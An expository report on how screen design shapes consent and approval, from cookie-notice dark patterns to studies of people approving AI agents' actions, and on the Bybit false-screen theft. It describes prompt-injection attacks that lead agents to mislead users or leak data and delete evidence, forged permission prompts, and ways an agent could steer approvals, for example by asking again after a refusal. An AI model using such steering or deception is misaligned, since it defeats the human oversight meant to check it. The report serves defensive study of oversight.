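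Most also said they pay more attention when a request seems risky. About 77% look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. But one interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, which fits the experiments on habituation.

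People probably overestimate how careful they are. In the same survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, compared with the 48% who said they read requests carefully. The participants were volunteers, some recruited from online groups about AI agents, and may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most programmers.

If practitioners do concentrate on risky requests, approving almost everything else is a sensible use of limited time, but a forger could exploit this by making a risky request look safe. Nearly all respondents (98%) said they were more willing to grant read-only access, so a forged request that presents a deletion as a read would reach people when they are least attentive. The same problem arises without a forger if a prompt shows a routine command and hides its effects, as in Zhong and colleagues' example.

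Some practitioners were also unsure what a refusal achieves. One interviewee had set OpenAI's Codex to ask for permission and refused several requests during a bug fix. The agent stopped asking but kept working. It may have found a permissible way to finish the job, but the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits they had set.

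## Field trials of consent dialogs and dark patterns

Google used a bright button to steer Chrome users away from dangerous websites. Many websites use the same technique to get visitors to accept cookies, small files that let advertisers and other companies recognize a visitor's browser. Even when a cookie notice is truthful and the website does exactly what the visitor approved, the layout may have determined the visitor's choice. Researchers have measured how often this happens among people who were browsing for some other purpose, as people usually are when an approval request appears.

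### Five ways to steer with a truthful screen

Suppose a recipe website wants permission to share its visitors' browsing data with advertisers. Its designers could use any of these devices:

- They tick the boxes for advertising and analytics in advance. A visitor who presses "Submit" to get rid of the notice agrees to everything they didn't untick.
- They put "Accept all" and "Settings" on the first screen. Accepting takes one click, but a visitor who wants to refuse must open the settings, find the right control and confirm.
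- They show both choices but make "Accept" bright and "Decline" gray, so that a visitor in a hurry sees "Accept" first.
- They remember a yes but ask again after a no. The visitor has to refuse every time, while the website needs to succeed only once.
- They label the refusal button "No, I don't want a better experience", which makes refusing sound foolish.

*Cookiescanner* (2023) describes a classification by Gray and colleagues that includes similar tactics under the names nagging, obstruction and interface interference. The classification also lists sneaking (hiding information) and forced action (making people do something before they can use a service).

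Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, examined 1,000 consent notices from popular European websites in August 2018. They found that 57.4% steered visitors toward acceptance and another 27.8% offered no choice.

### What European law counts as consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", which the person must give through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, explain what this means for a cookie notice:

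- Scrolling or continuing to browse does not count as consent.
- Leaving a pre-ticked box alone does not count either. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that this was already true under the previous law.
- Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.
- People must be able to agree to each purpose separately, and the notice must name every organization that will process the data.
- The company must be able to demonstrate that it has valid consent.

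An ordinary log of clicks can't meet the last requirement by itself.

In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues used a program to scan the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom and collected 680 notices built with the five leading consent tools. They checked the notices against three minimum conditions: visitors had to take an explicit action to consent, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could be pre-ticked. Of these websites, 11.8% met all three. Half had no "Reject all" button, 56.2% pre-ticked optional boxes, and 16.8% treated visiting the site as consent.

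Informed consent was also unrealistic on many of these sites. The sites that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315, and their descriptions would have taken an average reader about half an hour to read. The survey covers practices a year after the GDPR took effect, and websites may have changed since.

### When refusing takes extra clicks

Nouwens and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the refusal button. They recruited 40 people in the United States, mostly students, and installed a browser extension that showed a consent notice on every fourth page. Over several days or weeks, each person answered 32 notices in eight designs.

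Removing "Reject all" from the first screen raised acceptance by 22 percentage points when the notice blocked the page and by 23 when it was a banner. People rarely looked for the missing option, and 93% of their interactions stayed on the first screen. Showing more detail on that screen lowered acceptance by 9 points when it listed the purposes of the data collection, by 20 when it listed the companies, and by 12 when it listed both.

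The sample was small, but each person saw every design, so differences between people can't explain the result. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a similar method. Its 563 American participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. A browser extension randomly chose one of six notices for each new website and carried out the person's decision where it could. The table adds the measured effects of two designs to the results for a neutral notice.

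| Setting | First screen | Accepted all | Refused all | Closed the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned websites | All options | 65% | 24% | 8% |
| | No "Reject all" button | 73% | 6% | 12% |
| | No "Accept all" button | 19% | 43% | 31% |
| Ordinary browsing | All options | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| | No "Reject all" button | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| | No "Accept all" button | 18% | 23% | 52% |

Hiding the refusal button eliminated about three quarters of refusals on the assigned websites, but acceptance rose by only 8 points there and by 5 in ordinary browsing, much less than in the smaller experiment. One likely reason is that fewer of these participants wanted to refuse, so hiding the button could change fewer decisions. Some also closed the notice or selected individual categories instead of accepting everything.

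Most American websites treat closing a notice as acceptance, but 52.2% of participants thought it meant refusal. Participants explicitly refused 16% of notices on average. When Farronato and colleagues counted each closed notice according to what the person thought closing it meant, they estimated that about 30% of users meant to refuse.

### The same click with opposite results

Utz and colleagues ran experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019. In the main experiment, about 36,500 visitors saw one of nine notices. Two of the notices listed the same categories of cookies and had a "Submit" button, but one had every box already ticked and the other left the optional boxes empty.

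The table shows how many people accepted everything, among those who either accepted or declined everything. The second row contains data from Cookiebot, a company that supplies similar notices to about 2,000 websites.

| Source | Optional boxes empty | All boxes ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping website | 0.16% of 1,239 | 83.55% of 1,380 |
| Cookiebot's customers | 5.59% of 1,135,090 | 98.84% of 1,988,681 |

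On the shopping website, only two people accepted everything when they had to tick the boxes themselves. Most people evidently left the boxes as they were and pressed "Submit", which meant yes when the boxes were already ticked and no when they weren't. The click is better evidence that they wanted the notice to disappear than of what they wanted done with their data.

The percentages look extreme partly because they leave out people who ignored the notice, roughly two thirds of those who saw either version. Among all mobile visitors, about 30% accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, and less than 0.1% did when the boxes were empty. The Cookiebot figures are weaker evidence of cause and effect because the websites chose their own settings, but they suggest that the pattern isn't limited to one shop.

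When the same website offered plain "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, more visitors accepted than declined. Many people are apparently willing to allow cookies if it takes one click, but not if they have to tick several boxes, so the empty boxes don't show what people wanted.

### Color, position and wording

Visual changes usually have smaller effects. In the experiment by Farronato and colleagues, moving "Accept all" to the top raised acceptance by at most 4 percentage points, and graying out the other buttons made no clear further difference. Utz and colleagues found a larger effect when they highlighted the button on notices that offered only "Accept". Acceptance rose from 39.2% to 50.8% on mobile devices and from 21.1% to 26.9% on computers.

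Position mainly affected whether people responded at all. In another experiment with 14,135 visitors, Utz and colleagues placed the same notice in six positions. When it was in the bottom left corner, 37.1% of visitors interacted with it, compared with 2.9% when it was a narrow bar at the top. The researchers suspect that notices lower on the screen covered more of what people were trying to read.

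The third experiment, with 32,225 visitors, compared the wording "This website uses cookies" with "This website collects your data". People responded slightly more often to the first. A link to the privacy policy had no significant effect on how many people responded.

Wording had a clearer effect in an earlier experiment. In *Trained to accept* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests, and button text that made clear the decision was voluntary, made users less likely to consent. The more the dialog resembled a software license agreement, the more likely users were to accept it blindly. Böhme and Köpsell attribute this to habit, because people usually have to accept a license agreement before they can use a program. The result is striking because users of a privacy tool presumably care about their data.

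Habit can also hide the effect of a design. In the first experiment of *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), most participants agreed to every request, and the researchers suggest that everyday practice with consent notices may have overridden the dark patterns being tested. Obstruction made participants feel more in control of their data, so asking people whether they felt free to refuse is a poor test of whether a design steered them.

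### Mild pressure and repeated requests

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) used large representative samples of American consumers to test designs that led to a purchase. People who saw mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely as a control group to sign up for a dubious service, and those who saw aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. Only the aggressive designs provoked a strong backlash. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has good reason to prefer mild designs, which people are also less likely to report.

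Repeated asking can turn a small chance of acceptance into a large one. If a person accepts a request with probability p each time, independently of earlier answers, the chance that they accept at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If someone has a 5% chance of accepting each request, the chance that they accept at least one reaches 64% after 20 requests. This is only a rough guide, because real people may become more annoyed or more determined as the requests continue. Farronato and colleagues found no significant difference between people who saw notices at most once every 10 minutes and people who saw them at most once an hour. But each notice concerned a new website, so the experiment didn't test the effect of one company repeating the same question.

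### How much of the answer comes from the layout

The figures from Farronato and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many answers depend on which buttons the first screen shows. On the assigned websites, people accepted everything on 65% of neutral notices and refused everything on 24%. At least 46 of those 65 percentage points would have been other answers if the first screen had lacked an "Accept all" button, as would at least 18 of the 24 if it had lacked a "Reject all" button. So at least 64% of the answers to the neutral notice would have changed under one of these two designs. The same calculation for ordinary browsing gives 52%.

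The estimate shows how few answers reflect a preference strong enough to withstand a little inconvenience. It doesn't measure how much companies distort answers in practice, because companies that want data have no reason to hide "Accept all". Approvals also differ in strength as evidence. The 19% who accepted everything without an "Accept all" button gave much better evidence of their wishes than people who pressed the only prominent button.

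Individual participants also changed their answers from one website to another: 30.8% did so with the neutral design and 68.9% across all designs. This comparison may exaggerate the layout's effect, because participants saw the neutral design only about one time in six and so had fewer chances to vary their answers.

In human oversight of software, an approval rate therefore partly measures the design of the approval screen. A company could raise its users' approval rate for an agent's actions from 90% to 95% by moving the "Refuse" button into a menu, without any change in the actions or the users.

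### Perhaps people just don't care about cookies

A skeptic could reply that most people see little harm in cookies and click whatever is easiest, but would decide more carefully if the outcome mattered. Some evidence supports this. People in the neutral condition accepted cookies more than 60% of the time, and Nouwens and colleagues' four participants who always accepted said they didn't worry much about privacy and just wanted the window to go away. Quick answers are also reasonable when questions are so frequent. Participants in Farronato and colleagues' study averaged 7.34 seconds on a neutral notice during ordinary browsing. The researchers estimate that if every website showed one, the lost time would be worth about $4 per person per week.

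Many people have preferences about tracking. In Farronato and colleagues' study, participants accepted cookies less often on adult, political and government websites. Of those who chose individual categories, 83% allowed cookies for preferences and functionality, but only 7% allowed them for advertising. Hiding the refusal button mostly affected people who would otherwise have refused, so indifference can't fully explain its effect.

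The evidence on regret is mixed. Nouwens and colleagues showed participants a chart of their answers and asked whether it matched their ideal settings. Of the 30 people whose responses they report, 16 agreed at least somewhat, 11 disagreed and 3 did neither. Some people may have accepted because they misunderstood the consequences. In Utz and colleagues' survey, 28 of 94 respondents thought declining cookies would prevent them from using the website.

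Higher stakes probably weaken the effect of layout without removing it. The subscriptions in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments were a more consequential choice than cookies, and steering still worked. The workers studied by Busse and colleagues became more careful when they could lose a bonus, but still sometimes accepted carelessly. An agent's request to transfer a large sum might get more attention than a cookie notice, but a request to run one more command in the middle of a long task is much more like the notice, since both interrupt what people were trying to do.

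### Equal buttons and dishonest designers

Regulators have punished some manipulative designs. *Cookiescanner* cites a case in which France's data-protection authority fined Google 150 million euros because the option to refuse appeared only after users clicked through the first layer of the notice. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission finalized an order in March 2023 requiring Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, to pay $245 million. Farronato and colleagues cite it as a case about interfaces that caused accidental purchases. *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement* notes that Article 25 of the EU's newer Digital Services Act also addresses dark patterns.

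Rules that require refusing to be as easy as accepting should help when a company wants to steer people but will obey a clear law. Regulators can enforce such rules with little effort because the number of clicks is visible from outside the company, and Nouwens and colleagues' program checked hundreds of websites in three days. The field trials also suggest that banning pre-ticked boxes and hidden refusal options would prevent more steering than standardizing colors.

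A dishonest designer could obey all these rules and still deceive people. The screen "Send March report to Anna?" could have identical "Approve" and "Refuse" buttons, but the email could still go to the stranger, or the "Refuse" button could do nothing. Nouwens and colleagues describe a study by Matte, Bielova and Santos in which 12.3% of 1,426 websites signalled consent before the visitor had chosen anything. Some websites also ignored a refusal. An inspector who looked only at the buttons would miss both problems.

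A consent screen is safer if a party with no stake in the answer draws it. For cookies, the browser could do this. Farronato and colleagues estimate that a single browser setting would be worth $3.70 more per person per week than the best possible website notices, mostly because it would save time, and 62.4% of their participants preferred such a control. But one setting for every website is a standing permission, which suits cookies, where the question is always the same, much better than sending emails or making payments.

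### When an AI writes the request

An agent that writes its own requests could reproduce most of the websites' dark patterns in ordinary conversation. "I'll send this in a minute unless you object" works like a preselected yes. Offering only "Approve" and "Edit the plan" hides the option to refuse, and "I just need this quick step to finish your report" makes refusing sound unreasonable. If the person says no, the agent can ask again with a different argument.

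Dark patterns can arise without anyone intending them. If a company rewards an agent for completing tasks that require approval, training may favor whatever phrasing gets people to approve. Companies can also find effective designs through ordinary testing. If about 60% of people accept a request, a company needs roughly 1,500 answers to each of two versions to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference. A popular product could collect that many very quickly.

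The cookie trials tested fixed notices written by people, so they can't show how strongly an agent could steer users through conversation. A conversation could be more persuasive than a notice, since an agent can answer objections and may know what the user is worried about. It could be less persuasive if users learned to distrust an agent that argued for its own requests.

The trials suggest that an agent should not control the buttons or defaults on the approval screen, because preselected boxes and hidden refusal options changed far more answers than whether the dialog said "cookies" or "your data". If the surrounding software fixes the buttons, the default and the number of times the agent may ask, the agent can influence users only through its wording. A company could measure that influence by randomly showing some users the agent's request and others a plain description of the same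 action, then comparing how often each group refuses.

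## Studies of people approving AI agents' actions

Usage records rarely show which requests were dangerous, so researchers have planted dangerous commands, false answers and manipulative web pages in controlled tasks and observed how people responded. Some studies count refusals, while others ask people afterwards whether they noticed anything odd, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

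### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran even if approved.

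Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's AI reviewer, a *classifier*, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
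| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A product that used both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers had refused at their usual rate the 116 commands that the classifier missed, they would have caught about 16. They apparently did worse on these, perhaps because the commands looked less alarming. A human check after an automatic one may therefore add less protection than their separate catch rates would imply.

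The testers caught the dangerous prompt about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Habituation or fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers. Testers who click without reading get through more prompts, so they may have been overrepresented among those who had answered 50. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the dangerous prompt's position, which would help separate these explanations.

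### What the testers could see

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that a test environment would contain any damage. That would make them less careful than programmers working on a company's live database. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

Anthropic does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts in everyday use. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command, so at least some of them were reading the prompts.

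Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it sells Claude Code and the experiment supported a change that lets the agent work longer without interruption. An independent team could repeat the test with other commands and with people working on their own projects.

The experiment measured attention, because the apparent danger was plainly visible in the prompt. The prompt was false, but it showed alarming text for a harmless action. A forger would instead show reassuring text for a dangerous action, and then even the 143 people who refused might have had no reason to do so.

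### Where the classifier fails

The 89% figure applies to clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of the agent's authority were not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0% of the dangerous ones went through.

Part of the problem was that auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without review by the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of the actions, and agents could often use them to do what they would otherwise have done with a command. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did review, and it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues designed the tasks to be ambiguous, so these figures do not estimate the classifier's performance in ordinary work.

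Anthropic had found a similar weakness in its own tests. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. It reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic, but the classifier also improved on a set that Anthropic had never seen.

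Participants in the 1,053-person experiment didn't have to judge ambiguous requests like those in Ji and colleagues' benchmark. Users might judge such requests better than a classifier, since they know what they meant by "clean up" and the classifier has to guess. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier is better than inattentive people at spotting obvious danger, but not which is better at judging what the user wanted.

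### Agents that mislead their users

An attacker who controls what an agent reads can make the agent mislead its user. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people through Prolific, an online research marketplace, to do ordinary work with an agent's help. Each person completed three of nine scenarios. In one, a hidden note in a résumé changed how the agent ranked job applicants. In another, an AI travel agent inflated one company's price so that its competitor looked cheaper. In a third, an email agent sent out private information and deleted the evidence.

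The instructions directed people toward finishing the job, such as choosing the best applicant. Li and colleagues waited until after all three tasks to ask whether people had noticed anything unusual or questionable. An answer of "Yes" or "Unsure" counted as *perceiving* the deception, and *identifying* it also required correctly describing how the attack worked. Among people who had seen only a general notice at the beginning, 8.6% perceived the deception and 2.7% identified it.

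Neither figure measures how often people caught the attack. Identification is too strict a test, because someone could rightly reject a strange ranking of applicants without knowing about the hidden note. Perception is more lenient because it includes people who were unsure. A person might also notice a problem but still accept the agent's work. Every scenario contained an attack, so the study also can't measure how often people become suspicious when nothing is wrong.

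The paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the sizes of the three warning groups as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, but reports an overall perception rate of 14.1%. The percentages most likely count encounters with an attack, three per person, instead of people. Either way, most of the deceptions went unnoticed.

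### Experts and confident users

Li and colleagues compared participants who had advanced technical expertise with the other participants, and also tested three kinds of warning. The table shows how often each group perceived a deception.

| Warning | Everyone | Technical experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder with every answer from the agent | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
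| A dialog that interrupts when the output is suspicious | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The experts did slightly worse in all three groups. In a scenario where the agent recommended a malicious software package, no expert noticed the problem, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues argue that experts focus on the quality of an agent's work and assume the agent is working properly.

The evidence for this "Expert's Paradox" is weak. With 69 experts and 114 others in the first group, chance could easily produce a gap of 2.8 percentage points, even if each person counts three times. A safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection. That still matters, because companies often defend approval prompts that show raw commands by pointing out that their users are programmers.

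Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but the more confident participants perceived no more of the deceptions than the less confident (8.0% compared with 8.9%). People who gave the agent low trust ratings during the tasks perceived 23.2%, compared with 7.0%. This doesn't prove that distrust protects people, because noticing something odd would also have lowered their trust.

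### Which warnings helped

Only 24% of people confirmed seeing the general notice, so its failure is not surprising. The interrupting dialog had the highest perception rate, but its five-point lead over the constant reminder is too small to show that interrupting people caused the higher rate.

The warning dialog prompted people to check the agent's work but didn't give them the means to do so, and it helped most when checking was easy. Perception rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task and from 6.3% to 40% in a cover letter writing task. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task, where people had to compare itineraries, and the email task had a similar result.

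The dialog appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, which the researchers knew because they had planted the attacks. A real product would need software to detect suspicious output, and that detector would miss some attacks and interrupt harmless work. After enough false alarms, people might dismiss the dialog as they do other repeated warnings.

Some warnings had the opposite of their intended effect. People who missed the deception often reported trusting agents more after seeing the reminders or dialogs. They took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

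### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Websites may also try to manipulate an agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 imitation shopping, video and social media websites, each with one dark pattern. They asked 22 people to do eight tasks alone and to supervise OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, on the other eight. Supervisors watched recordings of the agent. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

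People supervising an agent avoided the dark pattern more often than people working alone for 10 of the 16 patterns, equally often for four and less often for two. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, but that count includes the four ties. One of the biggest gains was for preselected settings, which people working alone avoided 33% of the time and people supervising avoided 80% of the time. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice could change a result by nine percentage points.

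The agent probably deserves much of the credit. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. In those five tasks, the outcome depended mainly on the person, and the results were mixed:

| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded checkbox | 45% | 82% |
| Preselected setting | 33% | 80% |
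| Pressure to share personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Even when an agent recognizes a sensitive step and asks for approval, people may give the wrong answer. For example, some participants registered because they were used to websites that require an account.

Supervisors also noticed less on the page. They reported no awareness of a dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones". Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Supervisors often avoided harm by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. Every task contained a dark pattern, so we can't tell from the study how often they would have stopped harmless tasks.

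### Faster checks and false confidence

People who review an agent's finished work usually rely on its record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, one participant read in an agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the shopping cart contained only two. In another task, the agent had to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of 12 attempts, it estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find, and only three people noticed.

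The second study compared ways of summarizing the record. People found 39% of the errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People used the two displays on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers linked a checklist to the full log and to screenshots. Each person judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

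| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Average time to find an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They made two more correct judgments with the new one because they rejected fewer correct answers. The new display therefore made people more confident in their mistakes without helping them find more errors.

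One possible reason is that the checklist was built from the agent's own record and so reproduced its mistakes. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, a green check mark appeared beside that requirement. Such a checklist can look like an independent inspection, even though it is only the agent's account of its work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks raised confidence.

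The study was very small, and the data barely rule out no effect on confidence. Participants also checked completed answers, not actions waiting for approval. But *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem among 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. Approvers' stated confidence would therefore be a poor way to decide which approvals need a second look.

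### Four screens for the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when the screen shows more facts, and whether organizing those facts around the action's consequences also helps. Each of their 80 unpaid volunteers used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of them malicious, involving email, cloud documents or purchasing.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
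|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% (66 of 120) | 91.7% (110 of 120) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% (52 of 120) | 90.0% (108 of 120) | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% (39 of 120) | 87.5% (105 of 120) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, assembled into an account of the consequences | 24.2% (29 of 120) | 85.8% (103 of 120) | 33.2 seconds |

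In the invoice example, the last screen would show that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The user's instruction to send only summary totals would appear above this. The action wouldn't be marked as a violation, so the person would still have to compare it with the instruction.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The assembled account reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment for differences such as the type of task, but the plausible range extended from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The account probably saved time, since people decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log. It gave no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

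Hossain and colleagues supplied correct statements of the consequences, so they did not test what happens when a statement is wrong. They recommend testing this, because a clear and confident summary could lead people to stop checking. They separately examined whether software can reliably produce correct statements, without human participants.

### One dangerous request in a thousand

In everyday work, far fewer than half of all requests are likely to be dangerous. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and only one is dangerous. If people behaved as the 80 volunteers did, the short description and the assembled account would give these results:

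| | Short description | Assembled account |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused, out of 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 999 | 83 | 142 |
| Chance that a refused request is dangerous | 1 in 186 | 1 in 188 |
| Chance that an approved request is dangerous | about 1 in 1,700 | about 1 in 3,500 |
| Time needed at the median speed | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours |

The catch rate for the assembled account was 91 of 120, or 0.76. People also refused 17 of 120 harmless requests. At that rate, they would refuse about 142 of 999.

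With the better screen, people refuse more dangerous requests, but over 99% of the requests they refuse are still harmless. For each additional dangerous request they refuse, they also refuse about 190 more harmless ones. Few users would put up with that for long, and many Claude Code users have already turned off prompts that interrupt them far less.

The table also shows how much an approval lowers the chance that a request is dangerous. That chance is 1 in 1,000 before anyone looks at the request and about 1 in 1,700 after someone approves it based on the short description, so the approved request is probably safe mainly because nearly all requests are. Approval based on the assembled account is better evidence of safety, since it cuts the risk by more than two thirds.

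These calculations assume that people would refuse the same shares of dangerous and harmless requests when danger is rare, which is doubtful. One reason is that a sensible person needs stronger evidence to refuse when danger is unlikely. The chance that a suspicious request is dangerous follows from

odds after seeing a clue = odds before × strength of the clue

where the strength is how many times more common the clue is among dangerous requests than among harmless ones. Suppose an unfamiliar file name is five times as common among dangerous requests. In the study, the odds would rise from 1:1 to 5:1, an 83% chance of danger, and most people would refuse. With one dangerous request in 1,000, the odds would rise from 1:999 to 5:999, or about 0.5%, and most people would approve. The catch rate would fall even if everyone read every word, and so would the false refusal rate.

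People would probably also read less in everyday use. The volunteers made only 12 decisions and soon had reason to expect trouble, while Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Many everyday requests are also obviously harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, and few people would refuse them on any screen.

If people refused 3% of harmless requests, as Claude Code users did, and caught 13.6% of dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, then out of 1,000 requests with one dangerous one, they would refuse about 30 harmless requests and catch an average of 0.14 dangerous ones. These rates come from different groups, so the calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how far results from a test in which half the requests are dangerous could be from everyday performance.

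The ranking of the screens might change too. The assembled account could keep its advantage because it puts the important fact in one sentence. Or people might stop reading that sentence after seeing hundreds of harmless versions, and do no better than with the short description.

Researchers use tests in which half the requests are dangerous partly because realistic tests take so long. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, observing 100 dangerous requests would take 100,000 decisions, or more than 900 hours of work at 33 seconds each. Anthropic's experiment reduced the work by showing each of many people one dangerous request among routine ones. A study that compared the four screens this way, and also counted refusals of harmless requests, would show whether the assembled account still helps people who are not expecting an attack.

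## Incidents in which people approved a false screen

Attackers have used false screens to steal money. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, after its executives approved what looked like a routine transfer. Investigators have described this theft in unusual detail.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept a large amount of ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency, in a *cold wallet*, an account whose keys stay off the internet. At least three authorized people had to sign each transaction, so a thief could not take anything with just one stolen key. The signers used hardware wallets, and they prepared and read transactions on a website run by the company Safe.

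Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to sign a transfer between two company accounts, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted in the Oman Observer. Half an hour after Zhou approved it, the chief financial officer called to say that all the ether was gone.

Zhou gave more detail in a livestream that night, which CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarizes. He said that he had signed last, and that all the signers had seen the correct address and transaction data on a page that came from Safe's website. He had not checked the data on his Ledger hardware wallet before signing.

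Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what had happened behind the page:

1. The attackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe and used it to alter the website's code.
2. The altered site worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers.
3. When one of them went to sign the transfer, the page still showed the transfer but sent a different transaction to the signing device.
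4. Once the device had signed, the page put the original details back, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.
5. With three signatures collected, the attackers submitted the transaction themselves.

The executives meant to sign a transfer of ether, but the transaction they signed instead replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the attackers had written. The attackers then took all 401,347 ether in the wallet.

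Two separate investigations reached the same conclusion about where the Bybit attack began. In an interim report published by Bybit, the security company Sygnia found that the attackers appeared to have compromised a Safe developer's machine (The Block, *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, 2025). Safe, working with another security company, Mandiant, also traced the attack to a developer's laptop (The Hacker News, *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist*, 2025). Safe had reason to prefer a different answer, so its admission is more convincing. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) names the culprit but does not explain how the attackers deceived the signers.

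### Three signers with one display

Requiring several signatures protects a company against a stolen key or a dishonest executive. It also protects against a false screen if each signer gets the transaction details from a different source, but Bybit's signers all got them from Safe's website.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking control of any one display, and signers always believe what they see. If three signers use three unrelated displays, the attacker has to falsify all of them, and the chance of success is

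0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

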